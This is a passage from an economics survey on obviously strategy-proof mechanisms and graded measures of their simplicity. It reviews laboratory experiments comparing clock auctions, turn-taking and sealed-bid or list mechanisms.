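They suggest measuring a person's sophistication by the highest *k* for which she plays *k*-step simple strategies correctly. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this idea, although it compares moves rather than people. Two students divided 20 units. Each had an ideal amount and earned 20 points minus the distance between that amount and her share. Both started with 10 units and could ask for one more, one fewer or no change. If one asked for more and the other for fewer, units moved from the second student to the first, one at a time, until either of them stopped the process.

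This mechanism is one-step simple, because if you move towards your ideal and stop at the next opportunity, you never end up further from it. Some moves need no planning. If your ideal is 3, holding at 10 earns you 13 points, while moving down earns you 17 even if you forget to stop and end up with nothing. If your ideal is 9, you need to plan to stop, because holding at 10 earns you 19 points and forgetting to stop could leave you with 11.

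Once their shares were moving in the right direction, subjects correctly kept going 96.8 percent of the time when this needed no planning and 93.2 percent of the time when it needed one step of it. When each subject was compared only with herself, the difference was about four percentage points and only marginally significant. Mistakes were much more common where foresight played no part. Subjects who had reached their ideal share should have stopped, but only 61 percent did. At the first move, only 57 percent asked for a change in the right direction, though in a third of the rounds both players wanted to move the same way, so the request often made no difference.

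## Can simplicity be graded instead of passed or failed?

Planning horizons grade mechanisms by how far ahead a player has to look, but they apply only to OSP mechanisms. Majority voting, median voting and, for most priorities, deferred acceptance cannot be implemented by an OSP mechanism, so they get no grade, although they are unlikely to be equally hard for participants. Several economists have therefore looked for criteria between strategy-proofness, where a player compares two strategies separately in each case, and obvious strategy-proofness, where she considers all the cases together.

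### Sorting the cases into groups

Ann, Bea and Cal are again choosing between a park and a library by majority vote, and Ann wants the park.

| Bea and Cal's votes | Result if Ann votes for the park | Result if Ann votes for the library |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the park | Park | Park |
| One for each | Park | Library |
| Both for the library | Library | Library |

If Ann treats the three rows as one group, honesty isn't obviously dominant. But suppose she splits them into two groups by whether anybody else votes for the park. If somebody does, an honest vote makes the park win. If nobody does, the library wins however she votes. So within each group, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying.

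Zhang and Levin call a strategy partition dominant if it is obviously dominant within every group. They derive it from weaker axioms about preferences, as they did for obvious dominance. A person who satisfies these axioms puts a probability on each group *B*₁, …, *Bₙ*, but not on the cases inside it, and values an act *f* at

*V*(*f*) = *P*(*B*₁) × *V*(*f* | *B*₁) + … + *P*(*Bₙ*) × *V*(*f* | *Bₙ*),

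where *V*(*f* | *B*) is a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes of *f* in group *B*. A strategy is partition dominant if and only if every preference of this kind favours it over every deviation.

Whether majority voting passes Zhang and Levin's test depends on how voters group the rows of the table, because the test takes the groups as given. Suppose Ann asks herself whether Bea and Cal agree, as a textbook would recommend, since her vote matters only if they disagree. The group in which they agree contains both the first and the last row, so honesty may bring the library there and lying may bring the park. Her vote makes no difference in either row, but she can't see this by comparing the worst row with the best one. Zhang and Levin suggest that a designer could influence the groups through the way she presents the mechanism.

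### Taking some people's plans as given

Arribillaga and colleagues instead divide the players into groups. Each player treats the strategies of the others in her group as fixed, one combination at a time, and assumes the worst or the best only about outsiders. A group might be colleagues who talk before a vote and know roughly what each will do. If all the players form one group, the criterion is strategy-proofness, and if each player is alone in a group, it is OSP. Merging groups never makes the criterion harder to satisfy.

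Suppose Ann and Bea form a group and Cal is alone. Ann and Bea vote at the same time. If they agree, the vote is over, and if they disagree, Cal decides. Ann wants the park and considers Bea's two possible votes in turn:

- If Bea votes for the park, an honest vote from Ann settles the matter in its favour, and nothing can beat that.
- If Bea votes for the library, an honest vote leaves the decision to Cal, who may choose the library. But a dishonest vote makes the library certain.

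Honesty passes both comparisons, and Cal simply picks what he wants. The result is always the same as under majority voting.

Ann and Bea must not see each other's votes. If Bea voted second and knew Ann's vote, she could plan to vote against whatever Ann chose. Cal would then decide the outcome whichever way Ann voted, so the inequality would fail.

The method extends to larger committees, but only if players can take almost everyone's vote as given. Suppose a committee of nine needs five votes to approve a grant. Eight members vote at once. The grant is approved if five or more vote for it and rejected if three or fewer do. If exactly four do, the ninth member decides. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, when approval takes more than one vote but less than unanimity, the rule passes only if all voters form one group or all but one do. If the committee is instead split into groups of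 four and five, the first voter to reveal anything might only change how many more approvals are needed, and the grant could still be approved or rejected whichever way she votes.

### How many groups does a player need?

Chew and Wang (2022), in *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle*, let the player choose the groups to suit the comparison. They illustrate the sure-thing principle with an example from Savage. Before a presidential election, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property. He concludes that he would buy it if the Democrat won, and also if the Republican won, so he buys it without knowing who will win.

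In their definition, a strategy *S* is *k*-obviously dominant if, for every deviation and every earliest point of departure, the cases can be divided into *k* groups so that, within each group, the worst outcome of *S* is at least as good as the best outcome of the deviation. The groups may change from one comparison to the next, whereas Zhang and Levin's player has to use the same ones throughout. Setting *k* = 1 gives obvious dominance, and *k* = 2 gives the businessman's reasoning. More mechanisms qualify as *k* increases.

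Chew and Wang point out that even the ascending clock auction can need two groups. If all the remaining bidders quit at the same price, nobody wins in Li's experiment, but auctioneers more commonly choose one of them at random to buy at that price. Suppose the painting is worth $10 to you and the clock shows $6. Under the random rule, quitting could win you the painting and earn you $4, while staying could earn you nothing, so the auction is no longer OSP.

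You can repair the argument by considering whether everyone else is about to quit. If they are, staying wins you the painting at $6 for certain, which is at least as good as a chance in the draw. If they aren't, quitting earns you nothing, and staying until $10 can't earn you less. So after a small change to the tie rule, the standard example of an OSP mechanism is no longer OSP, though the auction is hardly harder to play. This is a good reason to want a criterion that allows for degrees of simplicity.

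The 15 median voting rules for three voters and five possible temperatures illustrate how the degrees work. They differ only in their two fixed numbers, and Chew and Wang's theorem implies that the number of groups a rule needs is one more than the distance between those numbers.

| Distance between the fixed numbers | Number of rules | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5 | 1 |
| 1 degree | 4 | 2 |
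| 2 degrees | 3 | 3 |
| 3 degrees | 2 | 4 |
| 4 degrees | 1 | 5 |

The five rules in the first row are the OSP ones that protect a status quo. The last row is the ordinary median, where the fixed numbers are at the two ends and cancel out. The theorem covers every order of moves, so no procedure can run the ordinary median with fewer than five groups.

To get down to the number in the table, the designer has to control what people learn. If the fixed numbers are 20 and 22, she first asks everyone privately whether their ideal is at most 20, is 21 or 22, or is at least 23. She asks for more detail only if the answers don't settle the temperature. Chew and Wang call such procedures gradual mechanisms and prove that a designer never needs any other kind. They range from asking everyone for their exact type at once to Mackenzie's round-table mechanisms, where everybody hears every answer.

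### A ranking of all strategy-proof mechanisms

Nagel and Saitto's *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* ranks all strategy-proof mechanisms on one scale, so that any two can be compared. It measures how much contingent reasoning a player still has to do to recognise her dominant strategy once she can compare worst cases with best cases. The ranking agrees with OSP and strong obvious strategy-proofness wherever these distinguish two mechanisms.

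Counting groups shows what such a measure has to capture. In Zhang's whole-dollar auction, a tie cancels the sale. If the object is worth $3.50 to you, your dominant bid is $4. The table compares that bid with a bid of $7.

| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding $4 | Payoff from bidding $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| $1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
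| $4 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| $5 | $0 | −$1.50 |
| $6 | $0 | −$2.50 |
| $7 | $0 | $0 |

Chew and Wang give a procedure that finds the smallest number of groups. It first groups the cases in which your dominant bid earns at least as much as the other bid's highest payoff across all cases, then repeats this with the remaining cases. The $7 bid's highest payoff is $3.50, and the $4 bid matches it only in the first row, so that row is a group by itself. Each of the next three rows also forms its own group. In the last four rows, the $4 bid always earns zero and the $7 bid never earns more, so they form one group. That makes five groups, and no other bid requires more.

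In the clock version of the same auction, one group is enough at every price. With sealed bids, you need a separate group for nearly every price at which you would win, so the number of groups rises as the steps get finer, and a pass-or-fail criterion doesn't measure that increase.

The count can also overstate a game's complexity. Zhang describes a game in which two players each pick a number and receive their own number plus a large multiple of the other's. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the multiple is 4. As the other player's number rises from 0 to 3, picking 3 earns you 3, 7, 11 or 15, and picking 2 earns you 2, 6, 10 or 14. No two of the other player's numbers can share a group. If 0 and 1 did, for example, the worst payoff from picking 3 would be 3, which is less than the best payoff from picking 2, which is 6. Nagel and Saitto's measure therefore puts this game in the most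 complex class, yet most people would see at once that a higher number always earns more. Under Zhang's own criterion, which compares neighbouring strategies, the game is easy.

### Selling several units, and matching

The Vickrey auction for several identical units charges each winner for the bids she displaces. Nagel and Saitto prove that the simplest way to produce its outcome is the auction Lawrence Ausubel published in 2004, in which the price rises and bidders say how many units they still want. A bidder clinches a unit at the current price as soon as her rivals want so few that at least one must be left for her.

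Suppose two bottles of wine are for sale, and your only rival wants up to two. The first bottle is worth $10 to you and the second is worth $6. You should ask for two until the price reaches $6, then for one until it reaches $10. If your rival drops to one bottle at $3 and quits at $5, you clinch one bottle for $3 and the other for $5. You would pay the same in a Vickrey auction if your rival bid $3 and $5.

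The auction isn't OSP. Suppose the clock shows $2 and both of you want two bottles. If you keep asking for two, your rival may never drop to one, and you get nothing. If you drop to one now, your rival may drop to one at $3, and you gain $7. But you can sort the cases by a single number, the price at which your rival gives up a first bottle. For any such price, you get your own first bottle on the same terms whether you ask for one or two, and asking for two may also get you a second bottle for less than $6.

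When the bids are sealed, you have to sort the cases by your rival's higher bid as well as the lower one. Suppose the lower bid is $3, and you compare the honest bids of $10 and $6 with bids of $10 and $5. If your rival's higher bid is $9, the honest bids get you one bottle and a gain of $7. If it is $4, the dishonest bids get you both bottles and a gain of $9. In the clock auction, if you plan to drop to one bottle at $5, you don't depart from the recommended strategy until then, and by that time you know that your rival didn't quit at $4.

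Nagel and Saitto also rank mechanisms that produce stable matchings, most of which are not OSP. In deferred acceptance, an applicant who lists three schools can sort the cases by the best school that would take her, given what everybody else does, with a fourth group for the cases in which none would. In the first three groups, honesty gets her that school and no lie gets her a better one. In the fourth, no list gets her a place. She therefore never needs more than four groups to see that lying can't help her. If every school ranks the same group of applicants above all the others, the designer can place those applicants first and then publish the remaining places. Later applicants may then have fewer schools to consider, and so fewer groups. This can make the procedure simpler for them than submitting one full list, even if it is still not OSP. With such a ranking, a designer can weigh simplicity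 against other aims, such as speed.

### Lies that look profitable

Other notions of simplicity extend to mechanisms that aren't strategy-proof. In *Obvious Manipulations* (2020), Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill ask which profitable lies a person could spot without reasoning case by case. A lie that is sometimes profitable is an obvious manipulation if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of honesty, or its best outcome is better than the best outcome of honesty. Li's definition instead compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of lying.

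Suppose the painting is worth $10 to you and the winner pays her own bid. Bidding $10 always earns you nothing, while bidding $6 might earn you $4, so underbidding is an obvious manipulation.

Now suppose a seller has two bottles and charges the highest losing bid for each. One bottle is worth $10 to you and a second is worth another $6. Your rival bids $5 for one bottle. If you bid honestly, you win both at $5 each and gain $6. If you bid for only one, the highest losing bid is zero, and you gain $10. This lie is profitable, but it isn't an obvious manipulation. Honest bidding could win you both bottles for free, and no lie can beat that. The worst outcome of honest bidding is winning nothing, and no lie can rule that out without risking a loss. Both auctions fail OSP, but only the first is obviously manipulable.

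Every strategy-proof mechanism, including the sealed second-price auction, passes Troyan and Morrill's test because lying never gives a participant a better outcome than telling the truth. The test therefore can't explain the mistakes people make in that auction. If your value is $10, bidding $11 has the same best outcome as bidding $10, but its worst outcome is losing money. Someone who compares the best outcomes with each other and the worst outcomes with each other would bid $10, but most subjects in the experiments overbid.

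### What a player must believe about the others

In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, your best bid depends on your rival's bid, which depends on what she thinks your value is and what she thinks you think hers is. Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, look for mechanisms that require less of this reasoning. (This Li is Jiangtao Li, not Shengwu Li.) A mechanism is strategically simple if a player can choose well using only her beliefs about the others' preferences and her certainty that they are rational, without knowing what they believe.

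Suppose a seller names one price, *p*, for a painting worth $20 to her, and a buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer should accept any price below his value, whatever he thinks of the seller. If the seller believes his value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, she maximises (*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*) and asks for $60. If she believes the range is $0 to $60, she asks for $40. She has no dominant strategy, so this mechanism is neither strategy-proof nor OSP, but it is strategically simple.

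A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need any beliefs about other players, so every strategy-proof mechanism is also strategically simple. Strategic simplicity therefore can't distinguish the second-price auction from the ascending clock auction. It concerns how much a player has to think about other people's thinking, which is a different difficulty from contingent reasoning.

Nagel and Saitto (2025) relax strategy-proofness for players who neglect the possibility that others may respond to their moves. Such a player uses a strategy that is best against anyone whose behaviour doesn't depend on hers. A mechanism is as-if dominant if every combination of these strategies is an equilibrium, so that even a sophisticated player can't gain by departing from hers. Nagel and Saitto use this to explain eBay's format, in which you enter a maximum bid, the site raises your bid as needed, and everybody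 sees the current price. Bidding your value is best against a rival whose bids are fixed, but it isn't a dominant strategy, because a rival may plan to join in only if she sees somebody else bid early. Relaxing strategy-proofness lets a designer show participants much more while the mechanism is running, and Nagel and Saitto argue that this openness makes the good strategies easier to follow.

### When the others know something about your value

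So far, each player has known what the outcomes are worth to her. A bidder for an oil field may not, because a rival's survey could change her estimate. She then rarely has a dominant strategy, since she can also learn about the field from her rivals' behaviour. Economists often look instead for an ex post equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best whatever information the others have, as long as they follow their equilibrium strategies. Li's *Obvious Ex Post Equilibrium* (2017) adds the worst-against-best comparison. The player still considers the worst and best cases over everything the others might know, but she assumes that they follow their equilibrium strategies.

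Suppose two companies have each surveyed half of a field, which is worth the sum of the two halves. Your half is worth $10 million. In an ascending clock auction, there is an equilibrium in which each company stays until the price is twice the value of its own half, so you quit at $20 million. If your rival quits at $12 million, you infer that its half is worth $6 million, and you get a $16 million field for $12 million. While the price is below $20 million, staying can't lose you money, and quitting earns you nothing. Once the price reaches $20 million, your rival's half must be worth at least as much as yours, so staying can't earn you anything. The equilibrium is therefore obvious in Li's sense.

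Bidding $20 million is also an equilibrium strategy in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. But this equilibrium isn't obvious, because the worst outcome of bidding $20 million is losing, while a bid of $24 million might win the field for nothing if your rival's half is worthless. The clock and sealed-bid auctions therefore still differ, although neither is OSP in this setting.

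The bidder in the clock auction depends on her rival bidding sensibly. If the rival's half of the field is worthless but the rival mistakenly stays in until $18 million, she pays $18 million for a field worth $10 million.

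## Do people make fewer mistakes in these mechanisms?

Obvious strategy-proofness and related concepts classify mechanisms by how hard they should be for participants. To test these predictions, experimenters implement the same choice rule with an OSP mechanism and with one that is only strategy-proof, then compare how well participants do. Kagel, Harstad and Levin made such a comparison with auctions in 1987, but it was small. People who play together for many rounds influence each other, so each group counts as one observation, and the 1987 comparison had only two groups per auction format.

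### Li's three comparisons

Li ran a larger test at Ohio State University in 2015, with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of each of three games. For the first two games, half the groups got the OSP version and half got the sealed-bid version. Li then randomly reassigned the groups for the third.

The first game was a second-price or ascending clock auction for a money prize. Each subject's value for the prize was the sum of an amount between $10 and $110 shared by her group and a private amount between $0 and $20. She knew only the total. In the clock auction, she also saw how many bidders were still in.

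The second game added a number X, between $0 and $3, which subjects learned only after the auction. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if she outbid the runner-up by more than X, and she paid the runner-up's bid plus X. In the clock version, the price rose another X dollars after only one bidder remained, and she won if she was still in when it stopped. If your value is $60 and the highest rival bid is $58, a sealed bid of $60 wins at $59 when X is $1. When X is $3, it loses, but winning would have meant paying $61, more than your value. Bidding your value is still dominant in the sealed-bid version, and quitting at your value is still obviously dominant in the clock version.

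Li included these "plus X" auctions because subjects were unlikely to have seen them before. Students may have come across ordinary auctions, and if clock auctions were more familiar to them, they would do better in those auctions for reasons unrelated to obvious dominance.

The third game was a serial dictatorship with four money prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Everyone could see the prizes' values, and each subject knew her own priority score but not the others'. In one version, subjects ranked the prizes on a list, and in the other they took turns picking. The prizes always add up to the same total, so a subject can't change the group's total earnings as she can in an auction. A concern for other people's earnings would normally affect behaviour differently in the two kinds of game, so it is an unlikely explanation if both show the same gap in mistakes between versions.

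The instructions never mentioned dominant strategies. Subjects who submitted bids or lists had 90 seconds to do so and could revise them as often as they liked. The clock auctions took about two minutes on average, and a round of turn-taking took 40 seconds.

The table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from the price under truthful bidding.

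| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Plus X | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Plus X | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

All four differences are statistically significant. They are also large relative to the profit of about $4 that a winner could expect if everyone bid truthfully. Errors were two to three times as large under sealed bids as on the clock, in both the ordinary and the strange auctions. Subjects improved somewhat with practice in the ordinary second-price auction, but Li found no significant learning in the other three formats.

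When people submitted ranked lists, 36 percent of the serial dictatorships ended with somebody getting the wrong prize, compared with 7 percent when people took turns choosing. The error rate with lists fell from 43 percent in the first five rounds to 29 percent in the last five, but this change was not statistically significant. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first and the best prize second.

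These tests had two weaknesses. The prizes in the serial dictatorship were about a dollar, and the same four people played each game ten times. A repeated game typically has no dominant strategy as a whole, because players can in principle reward or punish each other later. In 2017 Li ran the serial dictatorship again with 404 new subjects, who played it once for prizes of up to $15. When subjects submitted lists, 40 percent of games ended with the wrong outcome, against 8 percent when they took turns. Those who submitted a faulty list lost $2.30 on average. The gap therefore persisted with higher stakes and without repetition.

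### Models that miss the gap

Several standard models of imperfect reasoning predict no gap between the two versions. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players think that others reason less deeply than they do. In cursed equilibrium, players underestimate how much other people's actions depend on what those people know, and in analogy-based expectation equilibrium they lump together what others do in different situations. In all of these models, players respond as well as they can to mistaken beliefs about one another, so they should still play a dominant strategy whenever they have one.

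Quantal response equilibrium describes players who choose somewhat at random but make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. Li found that its standard versions predict too much early quitting in clock auctions. Simulations also suggested larger errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions, the reverse of what Li's subjects did. The predictions go wrong because a clock auction requires a decision at every price step. If a bidder had a 1 percent chance of quitting by accident at each 25-cent step, she would leave early 55 percent of the time during a climb of $20. Li's subjects quit early much less often than that.

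The auction result has held up. Zhang reports that when later experimenters reran Li's design to separate the causes of the improvement, bidders again deviated more from their values under sealed bids than in the clock auction.

The size of the gain may depend on who is playing. Schneider and Porter (2020), in *Effects of experience, choice architecture, and cognitive reflection in strategyproof mechanisms*, had subjects take part in both strategy-proof and OSP mechanisms. Subjects high in cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, performed substantially better than those low in it. The gap narrowed as people gained experience, and the choice among strategically equivalent mechanisms could also narrow it. Schneider and Porter conclude that experience can substitute for reflection. A simpler mechanism may therefore matter most for less reflective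 people who use it only once, such as applicants to a school. An average over students in a laboratory could understate the benefit to them.

### Lists, menus and turns

Unlike submitting a list, taking turns makes the honest choice obviously dominant and asks for one object instead of a full ranking. Bo and Hakimov (2024) tested a family of mechanisms that have only the second feature. In a pick-an-object mechanism, each person picks one object from a menu. If the mechanism later rejects her pick, she picks again from a smaller menu. When the procedure ends, she gets the last object she picked.

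A designer can run a serial dictatorship by having everyone pick an object at the same time. The person with the highest priority keeps hers, and anyone else who picked it chooses again. Then the person with the second-highest priority keeps hers, and so on. Picking your favourite from each menu is dominant but not obviously dominant. If you prefer A to B and B to C, picking A could leave you with C, while picking B could get you B. The method is attractive because it also works for rules without an OSP mechanism, such as deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with general priorities.

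Bo and Hakimov recruited 296 students in Berlin and put them in groups of eight, with eight objects to assign. A subject earned €22 for her favourite object and €3 less for each step down her ranking. She knew her own ranking but not the others'. Some subjects submitted lists in all 21 rounds, some used pick-an-object mechanisms, and some used OSP mechanisms.

The first seven rounds used top trading cycles with arbitrary priorities. The next seven used top trading cycles with acyclic priorities, for which an OSP mechanism exists. The last seven used serial dictatorship. The OSP group played with acyclic priorities in the first 14 rounds because it had no mechanism for arbitrary priorities. The table gives the percentage of subjects who followed the truthful strategy.

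| Rule | Lists | Pick-an-object | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, arbitrary priorities | 35 | 55 | None exists |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56 | 67 | 77 |
| Serial dictatorship | 72 | 75 | 98 |

Every difference within a row is significant except the one between 72 and 75. The truthful strategy is dominant in all of these mechanisms apart from pick-an-object top trading cycles, where it is best only if the other players follow it too.

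The test for truthfulness was stricter for lists than for the other two. A list counted as truthful only if all eight objects were in the right order, even though the bottom of a list rarely matters. When Bo and Hakimov checked each list only as far as the object the subject received, pick-an-object no longer had a significant advantage over lists under acyclic priorities. Its advantage under arbitrary priorities remained, as did the lead of the OSP mechanisms.

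The order of the games also favours the OSP group, which had 14 rounds of practice with obvious choices before it reached serial dictatorship. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the group was already more truthful in its first seven rounds than the other groups were later, and a separate experiment with turn-taking alone produced a similar rate of truthful play.

Even in the OSP version of top trading cycles, 23 percent of subjects did not follow the truthful strategy. Subjects made many more mistakes when the right move was to pass than when it was to clinch. Both moves are obvious under Li's criterion, but only clinching meets the standard of strong obvious strategy-proofness.

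Mechanisms that raised truthful play more did not always give people better objects. Zhang points to the average position of each person's object in her true ranking. By this measure, in serial dictatorship, pick-an-object gave people significantly better objects than lists did, although it hardly raised truthful play. The OSP mechanisms raised truthful play a great deal, to 98 and 77 percent, but gave people objects no better than those they got under pick-an-object.

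Mistakes can leave the average outcome about the same for two reasons. If a low-priority subject skips her favourite because she expects to lose it, and she is right, her mistake doesn't change which object she gets. And since all eight objects always go to somebody, a mistake that leaves one person worse off can give another person something better.

### A procedure that didn't help

The experiment in which two students divided 20 units produced a clearer failure. Brown and colleagues wanted to implement the uniform rule, under which each person gets 10 units if both want more than 10 or both want fewer. Otherwise, the person whose ideal is nearer to 10 gets their ideal amount, and the other gets the rest. In the simplest alternative to the step-by-step OSP procedure, the two students reported their ideals at the same time, and a computer applied the rule.

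In the OSP procedure, 68 percent of decisions agreed with the dominant strategy, while only 35 percent of the simultaneous reports were truthful. But an OSP player had to make several decisions in a row, and only 46 percent of players made no visible mistake. Even that figure is too high, because a partner could end the game before a player made a mistake. The OSP procedure produced the right division less often than simultaneous reports did, in 44 percent of games compared with 49 percent, though the difference is not significant.

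Suppose Ann's ideal is 16 units and Bea's is 4. Starting from 10 each, the procedure reaches the right division only if all of the following happen (the percentages are subjects' success rates at each kind of move):

1. Ann asks for more and Bea asks for fewer (57 percent each).
2. Both let the shares move on five more times (about 95 percent each time).
3. At 16 and 4, at least one of them stops the process (61 percent each).

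If the mistakes are independent, a pair with these ideals reaches the right division with probability 0.57² × 0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.39²), or about 16 percent. In the experiment, such pairs reached it 20 percent of the time.

Misreports do less harm in the simultaneous version. If Ann truthfully reports 16, Bea can report anything from 0 to 4 and Ann still gets 16 and Bea 4. Subjects could see each other's ideals, which made it easier to aim for the right division, and 71 percent of them chose a best response to the other person's actual report, twice as many as told the truth. But in the OSP procedure, an early stop by either person ends the game for both.

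The table shows how often pairs reached the right division, arranged by the number of moves that the OSP procedure needed.

| Ideals | Moves needed | Simultaneous reports | OSP procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 79% | 70% |
| 15 and 16 | 1 | 87% | 74% |
| 9 and 11 | 2 | 37% | 50% |
| 3 and 13 | 4 | 42% | 24% |
| 5 and 17 | 6 | 21% | 26% |
| 16 and 4 | 7 | 27% | 20% |

The first two rows are easy for everyone, because the right division is 10 each and more than half of all possible pairs of reports produce it. In the other rows, the OSP procedure did best with the pair that needed only two moves. The pattern isn't perfect, since the OSP procedure was also slightly ahead with ideals of 5 and 17.

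Subjects had particular trouble with stopping. Comparing each subject only with herself, Brown and colleagues found that subjects were 42 percentage points less likely to choose correctly when the right choice was to stop. When the first request had sent the shares the wrong way, subjects took only 28 percent of their opportunities to stop them. The shares kept moving if a player did nothing, so some subjects who correctly carried on may just have been inactive.

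The comparison is less clean than Li's because Brown and colleagues ran the simultaneous version in 2017 and the OSP procedure in 2021, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. Still, the OSP procedure left room for improvement. In a third version, which is not OSP, students reported simultaneously but could see each other's tentative reports and change their own until time ran out. Pairs in this version reached the right division 74 percent of the time. The division is always right if one student reports truthfully and the other responds as well as she can.

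### Fewer mistakes, but not always better outcomes

In the same experiment, the rate of mistakes can be quite different from the rate of bad outcomes. In Li's original serial dictatorship, 29 percent of the lists contained an error. If errors had fallen on people at random, about three-quarters of the games would have included at least one faulty list, yet only 36 percent of games ended in the wrong outcome. Many errors had no effect because they concerned prizes that were already taken when the person's turn came, or that she would never have reached on her list.

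When people take turns, every mistake changes the outcome, because anyone who picks a lesser prize gets it. Each game has three real choices, so a wrong outcome in 7 percent of games means about one bad pick in forty. Turn-taking therefore cut the rate of mistakes by a factor of about twelve, but the rate of wrong outcomes by a factor of about five.

The rationing experiment is the extreme case, because its OSP version led to more correct decisions but not to better outcomes. Many mistakes in the simultaneous version didn't affect the outcome, while the OSP version required many correct decisions in a row. A long procedure does less harm in an auction, where a bidder who quits a dollar early changes the price by at most a dollar. The OSP rationing procedure did no better even when near misses are counted as successes, since pairs came within one point of an efficient division in 64 percent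 of the OSP games and 69 percent of the simultaneous ones.

Zhang, who collected these and several other comparisons in 2026, judges the evidence for obvious strategy-proofness favourable on balance. In every direct comparison here, people chose the dominant action more often in the OSP version than when they submitted a single bid, list or report. Outcomes improved substantially in Li's auctions and serial dictatorships. However, outcomes in Bo and Hakimov's experiment were no better than under a mechanism that isn't OSP, and those in the rationing experiment were no better than under simultaneous reports.

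## Is it obviousness that helps, or something else?

Li's experiment changed several things at once by replacing sealed bids with a clock. In the clock auction, bidders decide at each price whether to stay in instead of naming one number, they watch the price rise, and they see rivals drop out. Only the first of these makes the auction OSP, but any of the three might explain why people made fewer mistakes.

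### A clock that bidders only watch

Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these changes in *Obviousness around the Clock* (2022). In a Berlin laboratory, they repeated Li's auctions with the same random values and translated instructions, and added formats that lie between the two. In one of these, which Zhang calls the passive clock, bidders submit sealed bids and then watch a price rise on a screen. The computer removes a bidder when the price reaches her bid. She can't act while the clock runs, so the game is still the second-price auction, and bidding her value is dominant but not obviously dominant. In another format, people bid on a live clock that doesn't show how many rivals remain. Each participant played only one format.

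The gap in the table is the difference between sealed bids and the ordinary clock in how far bids were from values, leaving out winning bids and the first three rounds.

| Format | Can bidders act while the clock runs? | Do they see rivals leave? | OSP | Share of the gap closed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | No clock | No | No | |
| Passive clock | No | No | No | About 50% |
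| Live clock, rivals hidden | Yes | No | Yes | 12% |
| Live clock, rivals visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 40% |

Half of the gain came from having bidders watch a clock after bidding, which doesn't change the rules of the game. The step that makes the auction OSP added 12 percent, which isn't statistically significant. The passive clock also reduced overbidding, the usual mistake. In the plain sealed-bid auction, about 40 percent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with fewer than 20 percent in every other format.

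A bidder who knows her own value has no use for seeing rivals leave, and the experimenters call the effect of seeing it puzzling. When they searched the data for a cause, they found that if a rival had bid within €2 of a bidder's value, her bid in the next auction was about €1.55 closer to her value. This was true only on the live clock with visible rivals. Bidders did not do significantly better on a passive clock that showed rivals leaving than on one that hid them.

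Kagel and Levin found something similar in 2009 with Ausubel's auction for several units, according to Zhang. They compared sealed bids with two versions of the rising-price auction, one that showed bidders when rivals reduced their demand and one that didn't. People bid closest to their true values when they could see these reductions. But that version gives the weakest guarantee that truthful bidding is optimal. Truthful bidding is only an ex post equilibrium there, not a dominant strategy, because a rival could make her bids depend on yours.

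Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback rather than by looking for it, however obvious it is in theory. How quickly they discover it depends on how the feedback is presented. To learn how people arrived at their bids, the experimenters fitted two models. In one, a bidder weighs all possible bids at once. In the other, she goes up through the prices and decides at each whether to stop. The second model fitted better in every format with a clock, including the passive one, and the first fitted better only in the plain sealed-bid auction.

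### What a defender of obviousness can answer

In the first round, bids on the live clocks were on average €6 to €10 away from values, compared with €12 to €15 in the three sealed formats. A school applicant or the owner of a television station may take part only once, so the first round is the one that matters for them. The passive clock can't help with a first bid because it runs only after the bidder has made it.

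Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that people are more familiar with rising-price auctions. When their subjects moved on to Li's unfamiliar "plus X" auctions, the live clocks had no advantage even at the start. But by then everyone had played ten ordinary auctions in the same format, so this wasn't a test of beginners. The experimenters also point out that a designer could let people practise against robots beforehand, which would give one-time participants some of the same feedback.

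The result wasn't significant, but with 64 to 72 people in each format, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of live bidding. When both clocks showed rivals leaving, people who bid live were about €1.20 closer to their values than people who only watched, even after an adjustment that gave the watchers an extra round of practice. With two extra rounds, the difference disappeared.

Two other experiments that Zhang cites favour the live clock in a different way. Georganas, Levin and McGee changed the payoffs from bidding wrongly and found that behaviour in sealed-bid auctions changed sharply. McGee and Levin found that similar changes made little difference on the clock. We would expect this if clock bidders see that overbidding is a mistake whatever it costs, while sealed bidders weigh up the likely loss.

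In the 2024 survey, Li accepts the passive-clock result and reads it as evidence that people bid better when the presentation draws attention to the link between the two auctions. Li then asks why thinking of a clock should make the best strategy easier to see. Perhaps a sealed bidder who pictures the clock can replace a hard comparison with an easy one. Obviousness would then still explain the improvement, but the easy comparison would come from the bidder's imagination rather than the rules. Li's definition depends only on the game tree, so it classifies a sealed-bid auction the same way whether or not the auction prompts people to picture a clock.

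None of this affects Li's theorem about trust. A seller who runs a passive clock has all the bids before the clock starts, so she can invent a rival who drops out just below your bid. As with ordinary sealed bids, this gives you a reason to bid less than your value. So although a passive clock may teach people to bid well, it can't replace a live one when they distrust the seller.

### Explaining the rules differently

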